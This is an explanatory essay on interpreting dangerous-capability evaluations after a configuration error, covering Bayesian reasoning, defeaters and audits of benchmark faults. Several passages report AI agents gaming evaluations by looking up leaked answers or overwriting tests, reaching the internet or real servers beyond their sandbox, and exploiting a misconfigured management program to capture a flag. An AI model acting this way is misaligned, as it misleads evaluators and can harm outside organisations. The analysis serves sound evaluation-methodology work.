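# Ruling Out a Dangerous Capability After a Test Failure Is Traced to a Configuration Error

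## What is a configuration error in a dangerous-capability test?

A dangerous capability is an ability that would let an AI model cause serious harm, or help someone else cause it. Breaking into computer networks is a common example. Developers, government institutes and outside firms test new models for such abilities. Sometimes a model does something alarming in one of these tests, and the evaluators then find that they had set the test up wrongly. They fix the setup and rerun the test, and nothing alarming happens. What they may conclude from this became a practical question in 2026, when Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Chaos Labs' company blog post *Capture the Flag* describes the isolation of those tests as incomplete.

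CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington policy institute, describes a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on some credible path to harm. An impressive skill may not meet that standard. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment does not provide the centrifuges needed to do it.

### How a test runs

Evaluators can seldom test for the harm itself, so they use proxy tasks that stand in for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the example of biological weapons. Evaluators can't watch whether an amateur builds one with a model's help, but they can check whether the model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test on synthesising a pathogen. In computer security, the proxy is much closer to the harm. Breaking into a practice machine can take the same steps as breaking into a company's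 server, and the main difference is who owns the computer.

In a hypothetical test of this kind, the evaluators put a practice server on a closed network, leave a known weakness in its software, and hide a secret string of characters in one of its files. They instruct the model to get into the server and return the string.

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, evaluators surround it with software that passes its commands to a machine and feeds the output back. The harness is this software together with the prompts, tools, network connections, time limit and scoring program. (Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the part that lets the model act from the part that runs and records the test, but "harness" here covers both.) A score always reflects the model and the harness working together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research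 Priorities*, a research agenda that scientists from 13 countries discussed in May 2026, warns that results may depend substantially on how evaluators configure the system and the test.

The marking program is called the grader. In the invented test, it compares the string the model returns with the string in the file. Other graders read the transcript, which is the full record of a run, or inspect the state of the machine afterwards. The choice matters because these methods can give different results. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that says at the end of its transcript that it has booked a flight. The agent has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

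A model's behavior varies between runs, so evaluators repeat the task. If a model succeeds on three-quarters of its attempts, the chance that it succeeds every time falls to about 42% over three attempts, which matters to someone selling a dependable product. For a dangerous capability, the chance of at least one success is often more important, because an attacker who fails can usually try again, and that chance rises with every extra attempt.

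Finally, the test has a threshold, the score at which the evaluators will treat the result as a warning. In the invented test, it might be a single recovered string in ten runs. Because nobody can run these tests continuously, developers often set the threshold below the level of ability that worries them, so that they are warned before a model reaches it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls this gap a safety buffer.

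When a result crosses the threshold, somebody should read the transcripts before anyone acts on the score, as Anthropic requires for its own tests. If the result stands, it can trigger measures that the developer set in advance. According to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks typically consist of if-then commitments, in which the company will take stated measures, such as restricting who may use a model, if the model reaches a stated level of capability. The levels and measures differ between frameworks. A developer can therefore hold back a harmless model because of a mistaken warning, or release a harmful one because evaluators wrongly explained a warning away.

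### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model's capability is what it can do, while its propensity is what it tends to do, or how readily it does something in given circumstances. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes the contrast in nearly the same terms. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction and add that a capability is always specific to certain conditions.

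Suppose the model in the practice-server test returns the string in three of ten runs. If the test worked as planned, this is strong evidence of capability, because the model did break in. It is weak evidence of propensity, because the evaluators had told the model to break in and the task may have looked like an exercise. The result leaves open whether the model would ever attack a server without being told to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a demonstrated ability is little guide to when a system will attempt the task.

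Suppose instead that the instruction names one machine as the target and forbids the others. The model gets stuck on the target and breaks into the machine beside it. If both machines are equally hard to enter, the evidence about the model's capability hardly changes, but the evidence about its propensity changes a great deal because it broke an explicit rule. If the model refuses the task in all ten runs, the evaluators learn something about its willingness to comply but almost nothing about its skill.

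A failed task gets the same score whether the model could not do it or did not try, which makes it hard to rule a capability out. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a system that communicates very well but will do worse at persuasion tasks because it has little tendency to manipulate people. Evaluators also cannot estimate propensity from general competence. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tested how readily models pick up dangerous tools, found only a weak correlation between a model's overall capability and its propensity for unsafe behaviour. Capability and propensity also contribute to risk in different ways. CSIS notes that a perfectly obedient model can be dangerous in the hands of a malicious user, while a disobedient model may lack the ability to do much damage.

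Evaluators who want to measure capability must therefore work to bring it out, which they call elicitation. They can use better prompts, better tools, more computation and further training. The *Singapore Consensus* also mentions testing versions of a model without its trained refusals and making small changes to the model's weights. Without such effort, a low score could mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluators failed to elicit it. For the same reason, the *Singapore Consensus* treats the worst behaviour found in a test as only a lower bound on the worst that the model could do.

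### Three ways to get the setup wrong

A configuration error is a difference between the test the evaluators meant to run and the one that ran. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the background conditions of any capability test: how the evaluators reach the model, its settings, its auxiliary tools, its budget of text or queries, and the hardware. An error can arise when evaluators implement their choice for any of these. Tests of agents, which are models that act over many steps, raise extra problems. One of them, according to the best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI-testing bodies, is configuring the sandbox, the sealed environment in which an agent works.

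The definition depends on what the evaluators intended, which has two consequences. One is that a test can run exactly as planned and still be a poor test. A multiple-choice exam on pathogens may run correctly but provide little evidence about what happens in a laboratory. That is a design weakness, and fixing the setup won't correct it. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the earlier edition of the same agenda, separates whether a test measures real ability rather than some artefact of test-taking from whether its results carry over to the outside world. Configuration errors mostly damage a test's ability to measure real ability.

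An unrecorded intention also leaves room for argument. If the plan for the practice server never mentioned the internet, an open connection becomes an "error" only after something has gone wrong. The 2026 edition of the *Singapore Consensus* asks evaluators to document the system version, the environment, the task, the elicitation procedure and the criteria for success. This record helps others interpret the score and establishes what counts as a departure from the plan before anyone has a stake in the answer.

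The field has no settled terms for the ways a test setup can go wrong. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes consistent practices for valid AI evaluation as only beginning to emerge. The working labels below sort errors by their effect on the result.

A *crediting error* records success that the model did not earn, through a faulty grader or leaked answers. For example:

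An earlier run has left the secret string in a log file that the model can read. The model copies the string and the grader accepts it, so the test record shows a break-in that did not happen.

An *access error* gives the model reach it should not have had, so that it really performs the flagged act:

> A technician forgets to close the practice network's route to the internet. The model follows the route to a real company's server, breaks in, and takes a file.

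A *masking error* keeps the model from showing what it can do:

An engineer sets the time limit to five minutes instead of five hours. In every run the model finds the weakness, starts writing code to exploit it, and runs out of time.

Crediting errors are the best documented, since they affect ordinary performance tests as well as safety tests. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* distinguishes two forms. A model may find information that gives away the solution, or it may exploit a flaw in the scoring program to get credit without solving the problem. In both cases, the model benefits from a gap between what the task should measure and how it was implemented.

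The labels classify results, so one configuration fault can lead to more than one type of error. If a test leaves internet access open, a model might find a published walkthrough of the exercise in one run and copy the answer, which is a crediting error. In the next run it might attack a third party's server, which is an access error. An evaluator who reports only that "the network was open" identifies the fault but not its effect on the result.

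Masking errors are the hardest to notice in a safety test because they produce the result the testers are hoping for, which is that the model fails. Anthropic advises that when a current frontier model fails a task in every one of many runs, the most likely explanation is a broken task rather than an incapable model. People building a product have every reason to act on that advice because they want the model to succeed.

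### Four claims in one sentence

"It was a configuration error" is a short sentence, and it tends to run together four claims:

1. The setup was wrong.
2. The error caused the flagged result.
3. The model lacks the capability.
4. The model is safe to release.

A speaker may mean only that the test setup was wrong, while listeners conclude that the model is safe. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the setup can be wrong even when the model is unsafe.

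Suppose the evaluators planned a two-hour limit for the practice server, but the harness allowed twenty hours. Although the setup was wrong, if the transcript shows that the model had the string after forty minutes, the result would have been flagged under the intended limit too.

Suppose instead that the string had leaked into a log file, and the model copied it without testing the server's defences. The error caused the flagged result, but that doesn't show that the model couldn't break in. Without the log file, the same model might have done so within the hour. The distinction is clearer with an access error. An open route explains how the model reached a real company's server, but the model still had to use its own skill to break in.

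A model that cannot break into networks, however hard evaluators try to elicit the ability, may still help a novice with a pathogen or delete a customer's files in a clumsy attempt to be useful. Ruling out that one capability removes only one reason for holding the model back. A developer might also reasonably release a model that has the capability, if access restrictions and other safeguards are good enough.

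Only one of the four claims implies another. If the error caused the result, then there was an error. Otherwise, each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Evaluators can use logs and settings to show that the setup was wrong. To show that the error caused the result, they have to compare what the model does with and without the error. To show that the capability is absent, they have to search hard for it and have grounds to think that the search would have found it. To judge that the model is safe to release, they have to consider all of its relevant capabilities, its propensities, the safeguards around it and the people who will use it.

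The evaluators find the route to the internet that they had left open, close it, and run the model ten more times on the sealed network. No run ends in a break-in. They had already established that the setup was wrong when they found the route, before the retest began. Which of the four claims does the retest support?

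## What does finding the error do to the original evidence?

When the evaluators find the fault, they have to decide what to believe about the model before any retest, because later evidence will raise or lower that starting belief. Finding the fault usually only removes some of the evidence that the model has the dangerous capability, which is different from the model passing the test.

### Rebutting and undercutting

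People reason from incomplete evidence, so a conclusion that is reasonable today may stop being reasonable once they learn more. The philosopher John Pollock called information that has this effect a defeater. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock, 1994) distinguishes rebutting from undercutting defeaters.

A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the conclusion is false. Pollock gives an example in *Defeasible Reasoning*. Someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, concludes that all swans are white, then travels to Australia and sees a black one. The traveller has to give up the conclusion but, as Pollock points out, has no reason to take back the earlier observations.

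The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes an undercutting defeater as a reason to doubt that the usual relationship between premises and conclusion holds in the case at hand. In Pollock's standard example, an observer sees an object that looks red, concludes that it is red, and then learns that red lamps light the room. Both white and red objects look red under red lamps, so the observer has lost a reason for thinking that the object is red without gaining any reason for thinking that it is white.

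A crediting error usually has the same effect as the red lamps. Suppose the grader in the practice-server test recorded a break-in, and the evaluators concluded that the model could break in. They then discover that the grader passes every run. The grader did record a success, but it would have done so whether or not the model had broken in, so the record no longer supports their conclusion. The model may still be able to break in, so their confidence that it can should return towards its level before the test, but not fall below it.

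To lower their estimate further, the evaluators need evidence that the model lacks the skill. The transcript might supply some if it shows the model attacking the server's defences for hours without success before the grader wrongly passed the run. That failed attack would be a reason to doubt the capability, but the evaluators should weigh it separately from the grader's fault. A transcript in which the model merely copies a leaked string would give almost no such evidence.

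Pollock adds two points that apply when evaluators withdraw a result. First, a conclusion can rest on several arguments, and it survives if any one of them does. If an outside firm has separately watched the model break into a similar machine, a broken grader in this test doesn't affect the firm's observation. Second, new evidence can defeat a defeater, which restores the original argument. If the engineers learn that the faulty version of the grader went into use a day after the flagged run, the flag counts again at full strength.

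Philosophers still disagree about how undercutting works. Sturgeon, in *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, describes a woman who sips some milk to find out whether it has gone off. She judges mostly by smell but thinks she judges by taste. Someone she trusts then tells her that her sense of smell has become unreliable. Sturgeon thinks she can reasonably go on believing the milk is fine, because she doesn't think her belief was based on smell. He concludes that an undercutting defeater works only in combination with the person's view about what the belief is based on. Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects this conclusion. *Undercutting Defeat*, another reply to Sturgeon, argues that Pollock's account is roughly right for beliefs that people infer from other beliefs but faces problems for beliefs that they don't.

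Evaluators infer a capability from records, so on that middle view Pollock's account applies to them. An organisation still risks making the milk taster's mistake. Suppose a release committee thinks its worry about a model came from an expert who read the transcripts, but the expert only skimmed them and relied on the scores. When the grader turns out to be broken, the committee will see no reason to revisit the expert's opinion, even though the fault has removed most of the support for it.

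### How far belief should move

Saying that belief returns "towards" its starting point doesn't specify how far it should go. Working that out requires probabilities, which Pollock didn't want to use to measure the strength of arguments. Verheij's *Arguments and Their Strength* shows how to meet Pollock's concerns and explains reasons and defeaters using standard probability theory.

The tool for this is Bayes' rule, which describes how a belief should change in response to evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.20 corresponds to odds of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. Judea Pearl's textbook chapter *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* gives the rule in this form:

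posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence is equally likely either way, so it should not change the odds.

Pearl illustrates the rule with a burglar alarm. An attempted burglary sets the alarm off 95% of the time, and on a night without one there is a 1% chance that something else sets it off, so the likelihood ratio is 95. But the chance of an attempted burglary on any given night is only one in ten thousand. Hearing the alarm raises that probability almost a hundredfold, to about 0.94%.

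Now take the practice-server test. "Capable" here means able to break into a server of that difficulty without leaked answers. Suppose that before the test the evaluators gave a probability of 0.20 that the model was capable. Suppose also that a sound test flags a capable model with probability 0.70, which is the test's sensitivity, and flags an incapable one with probability 0.02, perhaps through a lucky guess. The test flags the model:

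- Prior odds: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25
- Likelihood ratio: 0.70 / 0.02 = 35
- Posterior odds: 35 × 0.25 = 8.75
- Posterior probability: 8.75 / 9.75 = 0.90

The evaluators then learn that the grader passed every run. Such a grader flags a model with probability 1 whether or not the model is capable, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that the model has the capability returns to 0.20.

Many faults invalidate only part of the evidence. Suppose the grader correctly passed successful runs but also passed 30% of failed ones. A capable model, which succeeds 70% of the time, would then be flagged with probability 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.79. An incapable model would be flagged with probability 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.98 = 0.314. The likelihood ratio falls from 35 to about 2.5, and the probability that the model is capable is 0.39. The flag is still weak evidence of capability, because a capable model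 was more likely to get one, so evaluators who throw the result out entirely are discarding some evidence.

These figures are for a single graded attempt. Evaluators usually make several, which makes a false flag more likely if the grader sometimes passes failed attempts. Suppose they make ten attempts and flag the model if the grader passes any of them. If the grader independently passes 30% of failed attempts, a model that fails all ten still has a 97% chance of being flagged. The flag alone is then almost no evidence of capability, and the probability that the model has the capability returns to about 0.20.

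Discovering a crediting error lowers belief in the capability below its pre-test level only in unusual cases. Suppose a programmer reversed the grader's output, so that it records a success when the model fails and a failure when it succeeds. When the evaluators discover this, they not only cancel the flag but also learn that the model failed, which is evidence against the capability.

### When the model really did it

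An access error is different because the recorded act took place. In the example from the previous section, a technician left open a route to the internet, and the model followed it to a real company's server and broke in. Evaluators first infer from the record that the act happened, and then infer a general ability from the act. A crediting error invalidates the first inference, but an access error does not.

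The technician's mistake also has little effect on the arithmetic. Technicians are presumably equally likely to leave a route open for a capable model and an incapable one, so the chance of an open route multiplies both the top and the bottom of the likelihood ratio and cancels out. If the company's server was about as hard to enter as the practice server, the ratio is still about 35, and the probability of capability stays near 0.90.

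That holds only for the level of skill that the act required. Suppose the company had never changed the default password on its server. A model that can't find software weaknesses might still get in half the time by trying common passwords, while a capable model gets in 70% of the time. The likelihood ratio for the skill the evaluators set out to test is then 1.4, and the probability that the model has that skill rises only from 0.20 to 0.26. The evaluators can be nearly certain that the model can guess default passwords and use the access they give, but they are almost as uncertain as before about whether it can do anything harder.

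*The Evaluation Trap* (2026) argues that inferring a capability from test performance assumes transferability, meaning that success on the test's tasks carries over to the wider ability. A real break-in requires evaluators to assume less, because the target was an actual company's server. They still have to judge how much that server, with its own weaknesses, resembles others.

### Explaining away

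A fault can also weaken the case for a capability by providing another explanation for the flag. Stanford CS221, a university course on AI, uses the example of a home alarm that responds to both burglaries and earthquakes. A traveller gets an alert from the alarm and worries about a burglary, then hears on the news that there was an earthquake near the house. The news should reduce the worry, even though earthquakes don't make burglaries any less common, because the alert was the traveller's reason for worrying and the earthquake is enough to explain the alert.

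This pattern is called explaining away. When two independent causes can each produce the same effect, seeing the effect raises the probability of both. Learning that one of them was present then lowers the probability of the other, but not to zero, because both can be present. For example, a burglar may break in on the same night that an earthquake sets off the alarm.

The flagged model can be treated in the same way. Suppose that before the test the evaluators thought there was a 10% chance of a grader that passes everything, and that otherwise the test was sound. The flag then raises two probabilities:

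| What the evaluators know | Probability that the model is capable | Probability that the grader passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After the flag | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| After finding that the grader passes everything | 0.20 | 1 |
| After finding that the grader is sound | 0.90 | 0 |

The two probabilities after the flag add up to more than 1 because both things can be true at once. When the evaluators find the broken grader, the probability of capability drops from 0.61 to 0.20. The broken grader fully explains the flag, so the flag is no longer evidence for or against the capability. The table also shows that evaluators who admit in advance that their grader might be broken should never have gone as high as 0.90 based on an unchecked flag.

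A fault explains away a result only to the extent that the fault could have produced it. A spelling mistake in the prompt is a fault, but it can't put a secret string in the model's answer. The overlong time limit in the previous section couldn't have produced the result either, since the model finished well inside the intended limit.

Pearl connects the same pattern to selection. If a graduate school admits students with either high grades or unusual musical talent, its students with low grades will tend to be gifted musicians, even if grades and musical talent are unrelated in the general population. Flagged tests are also a selected group. Faults and capable models may be unrelated across all tests, but among flagged tests, those with a sound setup will involve a capable model more often than those with a fault. If evaluators investigate a flag thoroughly and find nothing wrong, they should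 be more worried than when it was first raised.

### When is it fair to blame the apparatus?

Scientists can blame the equipment for any surprising result. According to the Duhem–Quine thesis, this is because they can only test a hypothesis together with auxiliary hypotheses, which are assumptions about instruments, conditions and background facts. When a prediction fails, logic shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the auxiliaries is false. Gershman (2019) notes that, if the thesis is right, people can protect a favoured theory for as long as they can think of new auxiliary hypotheses to blame.

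AI evaluation has the same structure, because a score depends on the harness as well as the model. We can expect a model that can't break into servers to be credited with no flag only if we also assume that the network was closed, the string was secret and the grader worked. If the model is credited with a flag, a developer who is confident that it is harmless can keep that belief by giving up one of those assumptions.

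Sometimes it is right to keep a theory after a failed prediction and look for another cause. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Some of them kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. They calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. Urbain Le Verrier, who had made one of the calculations, later proposed another hidden planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found it, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit without it. The two proposals looked much alike when Le Verrier made them, but astronomers could test each one by looking for the planet where it was predicted to be.

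Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, separate a logical version of the problem from an epistemic one. If investigators have only the failed prediction, they can't tell which assumption is at fault. In practice they usually know more, and what they know can justify suspecting one assumption in particular. For a flagged AI test, three kinds of information are most useful for this.

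The evaluators need evidence of the fault that doesn't come from the result. If they argue that the grader must be broken because the model could never have done that, they assume the model lacks the capability, which is the question being tested. They would do better to give the grader a run that the engineers know has failed and see whether the grader passes it. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) argues that scientists can test auxiliary assumptions in their own right, and *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) does this for an AI benchmark. It audits the harness as software, and its tests of the judging program found a defect.

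Independent evidence of a fault doesn't show whether the fault affected the result. A test harness has many parts, and anyone who searches it for long enough will probably find something wrong. If evaluators search only after results they dislike, they will find faults mostly in the tests that raised alarms, even if the other tests have just as many.

The fault should therefore also explain the size and pattern of the result. It doesn't in an example Sturgeon uses to illustrate undercutting. He imagines a pollster who asks 1,000 Texans how they will vote and finds that 87% say Republican. The pollster then learns that the respondents chose their answers by flipping coins. The example works as a case of undercutting because Sturgeon stipulates the coin flips. But fair coins would be expected to give a figure close to 50%, and 870 heads in 1,000 flips is extremely unlikely. A real pollster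 who heard the coin-flip story should conclude that it was false, or that something else was also affecting the result.

The same check works on the leaky grader. If it independently passes 30% of failed runs, an incapable model should pass about three runs in ten. The fault would produce ten passes out of ten only about six times in a million, so if the record shows that result, something else must be responsible for most of the passes, perhaps a worse fault or the model's skill. The pattern across runs can be just as informative. If the explanation is that the model copied a string left in a log file, it should return the string only in runs where it opened that file or otherwise came across its contents. A single run in which it returned the string without access to the leak would need a different explanation.

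Engineers who blame the apparatus should run a new test that could prove that explanation wrong. They can repair the grader and rescore the existing transcripts, which takes little work and doesn't require rerunning the model. If the repaired grader still finds successes, the fault doesn't fully explain the original result. Physicists did something comparable after neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. They traced the result to a badly connected cable, then checked how the cable affected their timings. Engineers can also rerun the model on the corrected setup, but how much a rerun with no successes proves depends on how likely a capable model was to fail it.

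An explanation that meets none of these conditions is only a guess. The evaluators may be right that something went wrong, but they should still think the model is about as likely to have the capability as they did right after the flag.

### But where do the numbers come from?

The obvious objection to this arithmetic is that somebody made up the 0.20. Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about the Duhem–Quine problem. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, used probabilities to calculate how much evidence bearing on a group of hypotheses should raise or lower the probability of each one. Strevens (2001), in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses*, replied that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution, and offered a different Bayesian solution. Mayo, a critic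 of Bayesian methods, goes further and argues that the Bayesian approach doesn't solve the problem.

Starting probabilities can change how much people attribute a flag to a capable model or a broken grader. Suppose a second evaluator also gives a 10% chance that the grader passes everything, but only a 2% chance that the model is capable. After the flag, that evaluator gives an 11% chance that the model is capable and a 77% chance that the grader is broken. The first evaluator, who started with a 20% chance of capability, saw the same flag and applied the same rule, but now thinks the model is probably capable.

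However, they agree about the direction in which the evidence points. Both became more worried about the model after the flag, and both should become less worried if they learn that the grader was broken. Neither should end up less worried than before the test. The following table applies the earlier likelihood ratios to three different starting points, assuming each time that the evaluators know which grader they had:

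| Probability before the test | After a flag from a sound grader | After a flag from a grader that passes 30% of failures | After a flag from a grader that passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

In every row, the evaluators' estimate of the probability that the model has the dangerous capability returns to its starting value if the grader was completely broken, and stays somewhat above it if the grader was only partly broken. Two common reactions to a setup error are therefore mistaken: treating the discovery as evidence that the model is harmless, and disregarding the flag when the grader was still partly informative.

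The reply has limits. Direction alone won't settle a decision about release, because a developer might reasonably act differently at 0.12 and at 0.72. The direction also depends on the assumption that a capable model was more likely to get the flag, which the reversed grader violates. And returning to the probability before the test requires knowing what it was, which is hard to remember accurately after a fright and then a relief. Evaluators can avoid this problem by writing down their estimate and their reasons before the test runs. *Position* (2025) argues that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, and recommends more broadly that evaluators treat a benchmark as a problem of inference and state their assumptions about capability.

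Some of the other numbers don't have to be guesses. Engineers can give a grader a few hundred failed runs and count how many it passes. Researchers can also check the 10% chance of a broken grader by auditing many tests and counting how often they find a fault that changes the result.

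## How often do setup errors change evaluation results, and in which direction?

Most public counts of setup errors come from audits of benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that developers use to compare models. Few benchmarks test for anything dangerous, but they have the same parts as a dangerous-capability test, including a harness and a grader, and outsiders can often inspect them. Auditors have found serious faults in many benchmarks. Some faults make models look more capable than they are and others less capable, so an evaluator who finds a fault can't assume the true score is lower.

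### Faults that hide ability

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model reads a bug description and must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the set in 2024, partly to avoid underestimating or overestimating models in the risk areas the company tracks. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and OpenAI kept the 500 that seemed sound.

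OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that found many faults the experts had missed. The audit covered 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details the description didn't ask for. For example, one test failed any solution that didn't use a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. Both faults are masking errors, because the grader rejects work that does what the model was asked to do.

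Those 82 problems are about 16% of the set. The true share is probably higher, because OpenAI looked only at problems that its model often failed. This audit would also mostly miss tests that accept incorrect fixes, which SWE-bench Verified has too. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of the problems without a correct fix. OpenAI also found that every model it probed had seen some of the problems or solutions in training, which raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Nobody has worked out the net effect of the faulty tests and training exposure on any model's score.

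OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, and then audited its 731 public tasks too (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*). An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and two groups reviewed them separately. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), and experienced engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

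Most of the faults in SWE-bench Pro should lower scores, but some tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The best models had passed 80.3% of tasks. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of that score came from tasks that OpenAI considers broken.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems written and checked by expert mathematicians, had a similar history. In May 2026, a notice on the research organisation Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives a higher final count, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, or 42% of the original 350.

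Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models broadly the same. Mistakes in an answer key would be expected to lower scores, because a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit, and a model that makes a mistake is unlikely to make the same one as the key. Such errors matter less for comparing models than for a dangerous-capability test, where the threshold is a fixed score and an error that lowers every model's score equally can keep all of them below it.

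Agents have more ways to fail for reasons unrelated to skill. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs and used a language model to search 1,634 of the transcripts. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent met at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. These obstacles did not necessarily cause the failures, since an agent can get around a crash and then fail because it lacks the skill. But an evaluator who attributed every failure to inability would be wrong in some of these cases, and couldn't tell which from the score alone.

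### Faults that inflate ability

Zhu and colleagues drew up a checklist for agent benchmarks and applied it to ten popular ones. Seven had faults in how they set tasks, and seven had faults in how they graded them. The researchers then measured what some of the faults did to scores:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | Some tasks are impossible on purpose, and the grader accepts doing nothing as the right response | An agent that does nothing passes 38% of tasks |
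| SWE-Lancer (programming) | Agents can overwrite the test files | An agent can score 100% without solving any task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The random tests vary too little to expose bad code | About 31 percentage points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | The grader matches answers loosely, and nobody checked the AI model that does part of the grading | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
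| OSWorld (using a computer, Chrome tasks) | Live websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 percentage points too low for one leading agent |

Most of these faults raise scores, but the figures measure different things. The τ-bench and SWE-Lancer figures are scores that a useless or dishonest agent could get, and a model that never takes the shortcut gains nothing from it. The KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from work that AI systems submitted, so they are better evidence of how wrong published scores have been.

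The case closest to a dangerous-capability test is CVE-Bench, which measures whether agents can exploit weaknesses in web applications. Zhu and colleagues found two errors in it that gave agents undeserved credit. For one type of attack, the grader looked for a certain command in the database's log without checking that the database had carried it out. Agents could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, which overstated their performance by 32.5%. For another type, agents were supposed to make the web application contact a forbidden server, but they could also pass by contacting the server directly. The researchers became suspicious because agents passed this part of the test so consistently. When they blocked direct contact, success rates fell by 10%.

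Leaked answers also produce unearned successes. Kapoor and colleagues identified eight cases in which an agent found the benchmark's answers online. They also had to drop their results for a ready-made τ-bench agent because they discovered, after paying for the runs, that its worked examples included real test questions.

How much a leak inflates a score depends on what the model could have done without it. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, reports an experiment by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor found that in 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro, the model had retrieved the published fix from the project's history or the web. When Cursor sealed the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

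In the original runs, retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of the 87 points, but the score fell by only 14 points when Cursor closed the leak. If the model still solved the tasks it had solved honestly before, it must also have solved about three-quarters of the tasks whose fixes it had previously looked up. That share may be too high if some leaks survived, or too low if losing the web had also taken away legitimate help. An evaluator who counted every looked-up answer as a failure would have scored the model at about 32%, less than half of the roughly 73% it got when it couldn't look up the answers.

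A leak of this kind affected a cybersecurity test in August 2026, when the US testing firm Frontier Security was evaluating Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that the firm had blocked most of the internet but allowed a short list of sites so that the test machine could maintain its software. The list included GitHub, which hosts the benchmark's files. The model downloaded them and read the answers instead of solving the task. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that the firm had not intended to give the model internet access. This therefore counts as a configuration error, even though the list worked as written.

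The looked-up answers make it unclear how skilled Kimi K3 really is, so a reader has to rely on other tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government institutes, found the model significantly weaker than the most recent leading models at cyber tasks.

An older case, described in OpenAI's (2024) system card, or safety report, for its o1 model, combined two faults with opposite effects. In one hacking exercise the target machine was broken, so the model could not complete the exercise as planned. As ZME Science recounts, the model then found that a misconfigured management program let it control the machines in the test. It used the program to start a new copy of the target that displayed the secret string. The broken target was a masking error, and the open management program allowed a success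 that the test's designers hadn't planned for. Getting the string this way is poor evidence of the skill they meant to measure, but the transcript strongly suggests that the model could diagnose a fault and work around it.

### How should evaluators score a run in which the model cheated?

How evaluators score irregular runs can affect the result more than anything else in the test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this choice with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Its test has more than 100 software tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

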